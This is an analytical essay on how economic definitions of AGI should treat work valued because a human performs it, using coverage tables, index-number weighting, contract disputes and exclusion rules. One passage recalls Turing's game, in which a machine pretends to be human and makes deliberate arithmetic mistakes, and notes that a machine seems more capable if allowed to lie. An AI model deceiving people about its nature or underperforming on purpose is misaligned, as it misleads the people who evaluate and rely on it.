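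If employment in care, teaching and hospitality grows, changes in pay there would help to explain why. Pay should rise along with employment if customers want more human work, but it will fall if displaced workers are crowding in because they have nowhere else to go. Imas mentions American telephone operators, who found other work but at lower pay after machines took over their jobs between 1920 and 1940.

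The price of computing power is an early sign of whether people are finding enough new uses for machines. Patel said that Nvidia's H100 AI chip cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had come out and the world had far more computing power. Trammell would expect this if new uses are keeping up with supply, but a temporary shortage could also explain it. The price would be strong evidence for his view only if it stayed high through several more rounds of increases in supply.

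It may be some years before any of these signs is clear. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030, and in its modest scenario AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by then. If change is that slow, most people will still be choosing between a human and a machine that can't yet do the whole job.

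## What does counting it do to an AGI threshold?

Suppose work valued because a human performs it makes up a share *h* of the denominator. If buyers accept only humans for that work, coverage can't exceed 1 − *h*, however good machines become. If machines can do only a fraction *c* of everything else, coverage is *c*(1 − *h*).

To meet a threshold *T*, machines must therefore be able to do at least *T*/(1 − *h*) of the other work. The table gives that fraction for four values of *h*. Values of 1% and 5% are plausible for today's economy, 30% is close to the broadest estimate, and 60% would be possible only after widespread automation. "Never" means that no improvement in machines would be enough to meet the threshold.

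| Share *h* | Highest possible coverage | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 90% | Threshold of 99% | Threshold of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 51% | 91% | 100% | Never |
| 5% | 95% | 53% | 95% | Never | Never |
| 30% | 70% | 71% | Never | Never | Never |
| 60% | 40% | Never | Never | Never | Never |

Raising *h* from 1% to 5% makes a 90% threshold only slightly harder to meet, but it makes a 99% threshold impossible. A definition that requires "most" work can be met as long as human-provenance work makes up less than half of the total.

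Nobody can say whether machines could ever meet some strict thresholds. Machines could meet a 95% threshold if *h* were 4% but not if it were 6%, and current estimates of *h* are far too imprecise to distinguish the two.

A small amount of human-provenance work matters even more when a threshold applies within every occupation, as the Forecasting Research Institute's does. Such work could be 1% of the economy and still prevent the threshold from ever being met if it made up 11% of the relevant tasks in one small occupation.

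### How falling prices can undo a pass

The table holds *h* fixed, but automation can change it. Suppose people spend 100 units a year, 5 on human-provenance work and 95 on everything else, and machines learn to do everything else. Coverage is then 95%.

The price of machine-made goods then falls by 95%, so what used to cost 95 units costs 4.75. People buy nine times as much, spending about 43 units. If they still spend 100 in total, the other 57 go to human-provenance work. Coverage is still 95% at fixed weights, which use each kind of work's original share of spending, but about 43% at current weights, which use the new shares.

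A system that could do "most" work before the price fell now fails the same test, even though it has lost no ability and people have nine times as many machine-made goods as before. This can happen even if singers and priests do the same amount of work as they used to, in which case the price of that work has risen more than elevenfold.

The verdict also depends on how much people want to buy, even if the system's abilities stay the same. If people bought 11 times as many machine-made goods, rather than nine times as many, they would spend about 52 units on them, and the system would pass. If they bought 20 times as many, coverage would stay at 95%.

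Aghion, Jones and Jones observe in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, often decline as a share of GDP.

Coverage falls further if the denominator includes only work that people still do for pay. In the example, once machines have taken over the other work, all the paid work left to people is human-provenance work, so coverage is zero.

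Statisticians face the same choice when they measure inflation. They can track the cost of the goods people bought in a base year (a Laspeyres index) or of the goods people buy now (a Paasche index), and the IMF considers both baskets equally representative. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Price index theory* describes one compromise, which is to multiply the two results and take the square root. In the example, that would put coverage at about 64%.

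### Togelius's objection

Some people think the problem of changing weights makes economic definitions of AGI useless. The computer scientist Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, argues that work becomes less valuable once a machine outperforms people at it, and that people mostly give it up and find something else to do. Someone living a thousand years ago could hardly have imagined that few of us would farm and many would be software developers or rheumatologists. Togelius finds it "preposterous" to claim that any technology would beat us at work we invent in response to it.

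He also imagines taking a large language model, a computer and a big battery back to the distant past. The model could give advice, but it couldn't milk cows or harvest wheat, which was the work most people needed done. The same system would therefore have high coverage in one century and almost none in another.

In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025), Togelius first tries to make the economic definition workable. In his best version, an AGI is a system that can do about 90% of economically important tasks, excluding those that require handling physical objects. It must need little instruction and compete with an average professional on speed, cost and quality. He then asks which tasks to include and rejects each answer he considers.

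If past tasks count, he says, we have already reached AGI several times. Monks used to copy manuscripts by hand, and typesetters had jobs until desktop publishing. If the tasks are those that were valuable in January 2025, AGI will mean something else next year. If they include every task that ever becomes valuable, we would have to wait decades to find out whether a system qualified.

The claim about the past is the weakest of these. The printing press replaced copyists, but no single invention could do 90% of the non-physical tasks of its day. The complaint about January 2025 isn't very strong either. A definition that names a date keeps its meaning, although it gradually becomes less relevant. Togelius is right that nobody could test a definition that covers all future work.

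His argument also assumes that people will keep outperforming machines at new tasks. Kohler, in *Will we ever run out of new jobs*, replies that this depends on whether people learn those tasks faster than machines do. If AI can learn a new task at least as quickly and as well as a person, and costs no more, it can take over each new task as soon as it appears. Farm workers could move into factories and offices because tractors couldn't do the work there.

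Learning faster doesn't help a machine do human-provenance work, because it doesn't make the machine human. People could keep inventing new sports, for example, and audiences might want human players in all of them. A reader told Kohler that people would always have things to do for each other in areas such as companionship, competition and religion. Kohler agreed, but doubted that everyone could move into such jobs. Togelius's objection is strongest against definitions that count human-provenance work, because machines that learn quickly enough could keep up with everything else.

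The term AGI may be useful even if the system it describes can't do everything people do. 4 Gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) compares AGI to a word processor. Word processors don't do everything that involves words, and people still get paid to write, but the software changed a secretary's job so much that we need a name for it. Similarly, AGI would do enough of the tasks people do today that employers would use it instead of hiring. This reading doesn't require machines to do whatever work people turn to next.

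### The work people do now or the work they will do then

Users of the forum LessWrong have argued over whether to measure the economy before or after it adjusts to AI. In *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, ParrotRobot (2025) points out that more than half of people in England used to work in agriculture, yet it would sound absurd to say that farm machines now outperform humans at most economically valuable work. ParrotRobot would therefore measure the economy after it has adjusted. By this measure, AI would satisfy OpenAI's definition only if it earned more than half of GDP and workers earned much less than half.

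Another user, robo, prefers to value work as people value it today. Robo imagines someone in 1800 who calls the year 2025 to ask how much of the economy depends on mechanised farming and how much on top hats. Both shares are tiny, so the caller concludes that neither will matter much, even though mechanised farming freed most of the population from farm work and top hats just went out of fashion.

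Robo's example shows why current weights are a bad measure of a technology's importance. Food takes up less of our spending than it did in 1800 because machines have made it cheap, not because it has become less useful.

ParrotRobot replies that, with fixed weights, ordinary progress can count as AGI. If people spent 50 years writing more software, until it could do half of today's tasks, nobody would feel that AGI had arrived. This is a fair criticism of the weights alone, but a definition can also require a single system to do the work, or set a time limit. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, with a best guess of three years. Fifty years of gradual improvement would be much slower by that measure.

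Robo also worried about a future in which AI can do any remote job almost for free, but human physical labor is still valuable. ParrotRobot answered that people wouldn't call this AGI, because AI couldn't do most of what humans were doing by then. That answer is reasonable for physical labor, since better robots would close the gap, but less reasonable for human-provenance work. In the example with 100 units of spending, AI earns at most 43% of income, so by ParrotRobot's test AGI wouldn't have arrived even though machines could do everything that doesn't require being human.

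### Counting all the work

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2026 that because AI's abilities are uneven, it could meet different definitions of AGI at very different times. Different ways of counting this work can have the same effect, even when everyone agrees about what AI can do. The table shows the earlier example under four counting rules, assuming that machines match people at every part of human-provenance work except being human.

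| Rule | Coverage before the price falls | Coverage afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Count everything at current weights | 95% | 43% |
| Count everything at fixed weights | 95% | 95% |
| Exclude human-provenance work | 100% | 100% |
| Exclude only the human aspect of each task | 100% | 100% |

Current weights measure how much of the economy machines could run on the day of the test. They are useful for predicting who will earn what, but companies can change the result by changing their prices. Suppose a monopolist owns the machines and cuts prices by half instead of 95%, and people buy 1.6 times as much. They then spend 76 units on machine-made goods, so coverage is 76% instead of 43%, and the machines pass a test for "most" work because the monopolist charges more.

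A company might also want to miss the threshold. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that a laboratory can raise money by saying AGI has arrived and avoid regulatory or contractual consequences by saying it hasn't. Under current weights, very low prices would help it delay the announcement.

Current weights also leave out most of the value of anything machines make almost free. Toner says some people who have thought hard about advanced AI expect huge changes that may not show up in economic statistics. She finds other indicators, such as energy use, more helpful.

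Fixed weights avoid these problems by measuring how much of a base year's work machines could do. Davidson, for example, weights cognitive tasks by their economic value in 2020. He expects Baumol's cost disease to reduce automated tasks' share of GDP afterwards, but this doesn't lower his measure of what AI can do.

Davidson's measure still takes some account of customers. He says AI can "readily" perform a task only if organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes, and could make them within a year. An opera house that replaced its tenor with a machine might lose its audience, so the tenor's work could fail the profitability condition however well the machine sang. With a threshold of about 100%, even a small amount of such work could keep AI from reaching it.

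People can manipulate fixed weights through their choice of base year and list of tasks. Someone who wanted to announce AGI early would choose a year when people did a lot of the work that machines now do well. OpenAI's charter is especially open to this because, as Aguilera Briones points out, whoever applies the definition has to select the occupations, and there is no public record of how the selection changes. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition compares AI with professionals' performance in 2025, which stops the human standard from rising but leaves it unclear whether occupations invented later would count.

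Fixed weights mainly leave out new work. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that didn't exist in 1940. A test based on the jobs of 1940 would have excluded all those jobs. Davidson acknowledges that the economy has no fixed set of tasks and that AI will help create new ones.

Some new work will be valued because a human performs it. A list of work from 1990 would include tournament chess players but not players who make a living by streaming their games online. Updating the list every few years would add them, but updating the weights too would bring back the effect of the shift in spending.

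### Excluding some of it

A definition that excludes human-provenance work measures how well machines do the remaining work, where buyers don't mind who does it. If human-provenance work is a share *h* of all work, and machines can do a share *m* of all work, none of it human-provenance, their coverage becomes *m*/(1 − *h*). Perfect machines can then reach 100%.

The obvious way to manipulate this rule is to exclude too much work. Suppose machines can do 60% of all work and human-provenance work makes up another 30%. Machines then cover 86% of the remaining work, which falls short of a 90% threshold. If somebody persuades the testers to classify another 4% of all work as human-provenance, coverage rises to 91% and the system passes, even if machines are just bad at that 4%.

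Excluding whole jobs also hides ordinary tasks, such as a nurse's dose checks, that testers should still count.

The weights also shift when human-provenance work is excluded. Suppose that, of the original 100 units, 5 go to human-provenance work, 10 to plumbing that machines can't yet do, and 85 to work they can do. Excluding the 5 gives coverage of 89% (85/95). Now suppose the price of machine-made goods falls by 95% and the quantity rises ninefold, as before, with the remaining money still split one to two between human-provenance work and plumbing. Coverage at the new weights is only 48%, because plumbing has become so expensive. But machines could reach 100% by learning to do the plumbing, which wouldn't be enough if human-provenance work counted.

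The remaining rule, which Grace and colleagues' surveys use, excludes only the human aspect of each task and measures how well machines do the rest. It tests more abilities than excluding the whole task.

The right weight for the rest of the task is harder to determine. For the patient who would pay $120 for a human's explanation and $100 for a machine's, it makes sense to keep $100 in the denominator and drop the $20 premium. Applying this rule to a sprinter's work would be nearly the same as excluding it, because few people would buy tickets just to see something cover 100 metres quickly.

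An AI developer could abuse the rule by describing its system's weaknesses as human aspects, for example by claiming that clients who don't open up to an artificial counsellor simply want a human.

Coverage under either form of exclusion is a poor guide to how many people will still have paid work. In the original example, machines reach 100% coverage under both, yet more than half of all spending goes to people. Someone who heard only the 100% figure might expect human workers to earn nothing.

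## Is leaving it out principled or question-begging?

If machines could do all other work, they would reach 100% coverage when we exclude work valued because a human performs it, but would fall short, sometimes far short, when we include it. Anyone who wants to announce AGI therefore has a reason to favor the exclusion. It needs a justification that would hold even if nobody gained from it.

### Is being human an ability?

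Most people use AGI to describe what a system can do, and being human is not an ability. A man who runs faster than every woman in the world still can't win the women's 100 metres, and a robot that outruns every human sprinter is in a similar position. The rules bar both because of what they are, so their absence from the results isn't evidence of how well they run.

The idea that a test of machine intelligence should leave out traits unrelated to intellect is older than the term AGI. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed testing a machine through typed conversation with a questioner who can't see or hear it. Turing wanted to test intellect, and did not want to "penalise the machine for its inability to shine in beauty competitions", or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He also saw little point in making a thinking machine seem more human by covering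 it in artificial flesh.

Turing was setting aside looks and physical prowess, so his remark is easier to apply to a sprinter than to a nurse. A nurse who comforts a frightened patient has to notice the fear and think of something helpful to say. Those are intellectual abilities that a conversation would test.

The aeroplane example also suggests that anyone who ignores the advantage of being human should ignore the advantage of being a machine. Some patients would rather have a machine wash them because it would be less embarrassing. If the machine washes them a little worse than a nurse would, it hasn't matched the nurse, even if patients prefer it.

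Scholars at the University of California, San Diego, recently argued that general intelligence needn't be universal, according to Erika Johnson of the university. People can't control eight arms independently as an octopus can, but we don't think them less intelligent for that. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his physical limitations didn't diminish his intelligence.

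*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes this approach furthest by scoring only mental abilities. Its stated aim is to measure human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, so it needs no exclusion clause.

### The case for counting what buyers pay for

"Economically valuable" work is work that buyers will pay for. Football clubs earn billions because people want to watch humans play, so a definition that refers to economically valuable work but leaves out football omits some of the work it should cover. Someone who favours exclusion could reply that OpenAI's charter also contains the word "outperform", which refers to how well work is done. The wording supports both readings.

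Some people also deny that AGI names an ability. The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares general intelligence to phlogiston, a nonexistent substance chemists once used to explain fire. In the post that compares AGI to a word processor, 4 Gravitons partly agrees with her, because intelligence consists of many separate capabilities and no rule of thumb works for everything. The blogger still thinks AGI makes sense as a type of product. If that is right, customers' tastes are as relevant to AGI as to any other product.

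There is also reason to include the work that people still do in a definition meant to track economic change. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that economists should distinguish the loss of paid tasks from the loss of valued human roles, since work also gives people status, skills, social contact and bargaining power. A measure that excludes work valued because a human does it leaves out the jobs in which people are most likely to keep these benefits.

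Finally, warmth and trustworthiness may be real abilities. Turing listed things that people said a machine would never do, such as be kind, make someone fall in love with it, or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought it would be idiotic to build a machine that enjoyed strawberries, but he added that this inability contributes to others, such as the difficulty of friendship between a person and a machine. Similarly, a machine that has never lost anyone may be worse at consoling the bereaved because it has to guess what helps. That would be a lack of ability, even though it came from not being human.

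Parents also have a reason to trust a human babysitter, because she could lose her friends, her job and her freedom if she harmed a child. A machine has nothing comparable to lose. However, its manufacturer could accept heavy liability, which some parents would find just as reassuring, so this reason for preferring a human may not last.

Some people want a carer to have feelings even if those feelings make no difference to what the carer does. Turing quoted Professor Jefferson's 1949 claim that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that we can't observe other people's feelings directly either, but politely assume they have them. If Turing is right, testers should count any warmth that affects how a carer behaves, because they can check whether a machine has it, but they have no way to check a machine or a human for warmth that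 doesn't affect behaviour.

### Three ways to argue in a circle

Suppose a company announces that its system is AGI, and critics point out that people still work as teachers, negotiators and nurses. If the company can always answer that customers just prefer humans for those jobs, no failure will count against its system. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) includes irrefutable claims among the problems caused by vague goals. Aguilera Briones argues that a system can meaningfully pass a definition of AGI only if it could have failed it.

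Intelligence testing has faced a similar complaint. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), a review of the assumptions behind AGI definitions, cites a 1923 remark that intelligence is "what the tests test". The worry was that researchers had dropped most of what people mean by intelligence and kept whatever their tests could measure. A definition of AGI would be just as empty if it covered all work except the work machines do badly.

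The same review gives an example that comes close to this. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that existing language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. This implied that arithmetic and sticking to the facts, which those models did badly, were less important parts, but the researchers didn't explain why.

Sceptics can also beg the question, by defining work so that no machine could do it. If someone insists that only a human can give "real" therapy, no number of recovered patients will persuade her that a machine can.

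The second circular argument starts from the claim that an artificial nurse lacks nothing except being human. This assumes that the machine can notice pain, catch a patient who stumbles and recognize when to call a doctor, the abilities the test was supposed to measure.

The claim combines two ideas that need separate evidence: that patients would want a human even if a machine were equally good, and that the machine is equally good. We can know the first without knowing the second. Catholics can say today that they wouldn't confess even to a very wise machine, although nobody has built one. Excluding absolution from a definition of AGI for that reason isn't circular, but it would be circular to treat their refusal as a sign that machines had caught up with priests at giving advice.

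The third charge applies to people who include work valued because a human performs it when they define AGI. If AGI requires machines to do all work, and some buyers accept only humans for some of it, AGI is impossible by definition. Requiring "all" is not unusual. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) quotes Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, who wrote in 2025 that people often see AGI as the point at which AI can match humans at all tasks. It also gives Google's version, which requires only "most cognitive tasks".

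Excluding this work just to keep AGI possible would also be circular, since it assumes that AGI must be possible. A better reason is that no machine could pass a test that included the work, so failing it would give no information. A pocket calculator would fail, and so would a machine that surpassed every human at everything else.

A harsh test can still be useful if a machine could conceivably pass it. Turing accepted that his game was unfair to machines, because a machine might think in a way that didn't resemble human conversation. This didn't trouble him, since a machine that passed anyway would have shown a great deal. A definition of AGI that requires a machine to do all human work, including work valued because a human performs it, such as a tenor's, is equally unfair but lacks this advantage because no machine could meet it.

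### Can better rules break the circle?

One remedy is to decide which work to exclude before testing any system. Aguilera Briones requires a definition to fix its range of tasks in advance. Anyone who changes the range later must declare the change, apply it only to future systems, and keep the old results interpretable. The company in the example then couldn't exclude teaching after its system had failed at it.

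Settling the list early isn't enough if the list is bad. A company could exclude all of teaching and nursing ten years before the test and then follow its own rules. The reason for excluding a task has to come from outside the list, such as from the rules of a sport, the law of a church or evidence about what buyers want. It also helps if the people choosing the exclusions have no stake in the result. Aguilera Briones treats their independence as a separate question, because an independent body can still draw up an arbitrary list and a company can draw up a rigorous one.

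Another remedy is to require evidence that buyers still want a human when the machine performs equally well. Suppose clients rate a human therapist at 8 out of 10, whether or not they know she is human. They rate a machine at 6 when they don't know what it is and at 5 when they do. Two points of the three-point gap reflect worse performance, and at most one reflects a preference for humans, so only that one point could be excluded.

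Clients' preference for a human may be more than a matter of taste, because if they know they are talking to a machine, they may hold back and recover more slowly. An honest clinic would have to tell them, so it would get the worse result. Turing's game allowed the machine to pretend to be human, and he expected it to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Testers therefore need to specify whether clients know they are dealing with a machine, because it will seem more capable if it is allowed to lie.

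A third remedy is to exclude only the human aspect of a task, as Grace and colleagues' surveys do. This limits the damage from a mistaken exclusion. If testers wrongly decide that patients value having a human nurse for its own sake, the machine still has to check doses, notice symptoms and find the right words. But it is difficult to decide what remains of a task without its human aspect.

Testers can also report coverage both with and without human-provenance work. If machines can do 88% of all work and human-provenance work makes up another 4%, coverage is 88% when that work is counted and about 92% (88/96) when it is excluded. Either way, the machines pass a threshold of 80% and fail one of 95%. Testers need to settle whether to exclude the work only if their threshold lies between 88% and 92%. Publishing the 4% lets readers judge whether the exclusion is too large.

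### "Run 100 metres" or "win the human 100 metres"?

Whether a machine can do a task can depend on how we describe it. An Olympic 100 metres champion's job can be described as running 100 metres very fast or as winning a race between humans. OPB reported that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds in August 2026, which is faster than any human ever has, but it couldn't have won the human race.

| Work | A description that a machine could satisfy | A description that rules machines out |
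|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | Run 100 metres | Win the human 100 metres |
| Hearing confession | Listen and give good advice | Grant absolution as a priest |
| Football | Win a match under the usual rules | Win the men's World Cup |
| Therapy | Help a client recover from depression | Give a client human sympathy |
| Nursing | Calm a frightened patient | Keep a patient human company |

Surveys of AI researchers mix the two kinds of description. Grace and colleagues asked when AI could write a song that listeners couldn't distinguish from a new one by an artist such as Taylor Swift. A machine could do this even if no fans wanted the song. Zhang and colleagues asked when AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2034. Bestseller status depends on sales, so readers who refuse to buy novels by machines could delay this however well the machines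 write, unless a publisher hides that a machine wrote the book.

One solution is to describe each task without mentioning who does it, and to weight it by what buyers would pay for the task as described. This gives sprinting very little weight and keeps most of tailoring in the denominator.

Leaving out work valued because a human performs it isn't neutral, since it favours results over how they are achieved. Google DeepMind's researchers made the same choice in their levels of AGI, arguing that results are easier to test. *Unsocial Intelligence* calls this choice value-laden because it affects which kinds of research get funded. It also makes the useful suggestion that a definition shouldn't settle a question that evidence could answer.

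For example, we don't know whether a therapist has to feel sympathy to help. If we define the therapist's task as "give human sympathy", we exclude machines before testing them, and if we define it as "produce comforting sentences", we assume that feelings make no difference. "Help a client recover from depression" is the best of the three descriptions because it leaves the question open.

### A sacrament, a football match, therapy and nursing

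Sacraments are the easiest of these to exclude. The Church decided who could consecrate bread and wine long before anyone built a computer, so the rule wasn't made to protect a claim about AI. Testers also don't need to match the machine's performance with the priest's, because a badly performed Mass is still valid. They can exclude consecration and absolution and still count preaching, advice and visits to the sick, so a machine that gave parishioners terrible advice would fail that part of the job.

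Football has an equally independent rule, but its human aspect is harder to separate from the skills it requires. If testers exclude the whole match, they also exclude balance, teamwork and the ability to judge a pass, all of which robots might lack. RoboCup, an international robotics competition, has long aimed for a robot team to beat the World Cup winners under the official rules by 2050. Such a match would be a good test of the robots' abilities with the human aspect removed.

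Such a match might have little economic value, because few people may want to watch robots play every week. There is still reason to include it in a definition that measures ability, but it could count for almost nothing in one that weights tasks by what buyers would pay. Excluding the human aspect of football therefore doesn't settle how much the rest should count.

Therapy is much harder to exclude fairly. No rule comparable to canon law makes a session with a machine invalid, and some patients have formed bonds with a chatbot. Until researchers compare human and machine therapists who are equally effective, the claim that clients simply want a human is a guess. I would count therapy in full and expect anyone who wants to exclude part of it to provide evidence. That could make AGI seem further away than it is, but excluding therapy without evidence would let a developer excuse a system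 that is bad at it.

Nursing needs the most careful division between what counts toward AGI and what doesn't. Dose checks and overnight monitoring clearly count. Comforting a patient takes skill as well as human company, so testers should check whether the machine notices distress, responds sensibly and leaves the patient calmer. If a machine does all this and the patient still asks for a person, testers could exclude only what the machine's care still lacks.

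Excluding all of nursing from a definition of AGI would be a serious mistake, because nursing is so large and most of its work doesn't obviously depend on a human doing it. Sacraments show that an exclusion can be principled, but they are a poor model for an occupation like nursing.

### Ability, employment and contracts

The right choice also depends on why someone wants a definition. *Measuring the right thing* (2025), a paper on choosing metrics for assessing AI's effects, distinguishes a broad concept, such as fairness, from particular conceptions of it. It recommends justifying a conception first and then choosing a metric that fits it. AGI is also a broad concept, and two conceptions of it, "what AI is able to do" and "how far AI replaces paid workers", need different metrics.

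Forecasts of AI ability should exclude the value people place on a human doing the task. If fans lost interest in human chess next year, computers wouldn't be any better at chess, so a forecast of what computers can do shouldn't change.

Forecasts of employment should count human-provenance work, because it may provide many of the jobs that remain. A score of AI's abilities is a poor substitute for such a forecast. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did before. A supermarket's website, for example, doesn't imitate a cashier. Measuring AI against human abilities may therefore reveal little about how useful it will be.

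A contract needs a rule that both sides can apply without arguing about whether work like a tenor's counts. Under the agreement that OpenAI announced in October 2025, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel verified that AGI had been reached. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from any reading under which AGI could be verified sooner, such as one that excluded human-provenance work, while Microsoft stood to gain from including that work. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI could previously decide on its own when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was said to be worried about a premature announcement.

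In February 2026 the two companies said their contractual definition of AGI hadn't changed. Two months later OpenAI announced that the payments would continue through 2030, subject to a cap, whatever progress its technology made. The companies didn't give their reasons, but a date is much easier to verify than AGI.

AGI can also be defined by money. Willison's history of the Microsoft agreement includes a version that used $100 billion in profit. Suleyman has proposed a smaller test, in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Tests like these don't need a list of excluded jobs, because a machine can earn the money without doing work that is valued because a human performs it, such as singing opera. But a company could make $100 billion from one very popular product, so profit is weak evidence that a system is general.

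The right definition of AGI for a law also depends on the law's purpose. A law that imposes safety checks on powerful AI should leave the human aspect of work out of its definition, because a system that can do everything except be a priest could still be very dangerous. Aguilera Briones notes that a definition meant to trigger protection early can reasonably tolerate some false alarms. A law that pays displaced workers should depend on whether they have lost their jobs, and might not need a definition of AGI.

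### Who decides, and for how long?

None of these choices is purely technical. *Unsocial Intelligence* calls AGI a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "health". It gives OpenAI's definition as an example, because focusing on economically valuable work implies that other work matters less. By that reasoning, the definition omits a volunteer's unpaid visits to the sick from the work it counts, even before anyone discusses an exclusion clause.

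Leaving this work out of a definition of AGI is a value judgement too. Being human isn't an ability, but that doesn't mean abilities are what a society should track. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues call it a trap to present such a choice as purely scientific. They would rather researchers stopped treating AGI as the field's main goal and pursued several more specific ones. Their advice is sensible for research, but contracts, forecasts and company announcements will probably keep using the term, so it is still useful to know which work each definition includes.

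A value judgement isn't necessarily arbitrary. For example, someone who wants to measure ability has good reason to exclude a priest's ordination but not a nurse's dose checks, and people with different aims can agree on both points.

Any list of exclusions will also go out of date, because preferences change. Patients who insist on a human counsellor today might be happy with a machine in ten years, and a church could change its rules. In the example with 88% coverage, suppose buyers come to accept machines for half of the 4% of work they had reserved for humans, and machines can already do that half. If we count human-provenance work, coverage rises from 88% to 90%, so the machines reach a 90% threshold without improving. If we exclude it, coverage stays at about 92% (90/98).

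The opposite can happen if people turn against machines. Reviewing the list regularly, for example every five years, can deal with both cases, as long as the reviewers apply a new list only to later systems and also publish the result under the old list. Readers could then see whether a system passed because it had improved or because people had changed their minds.
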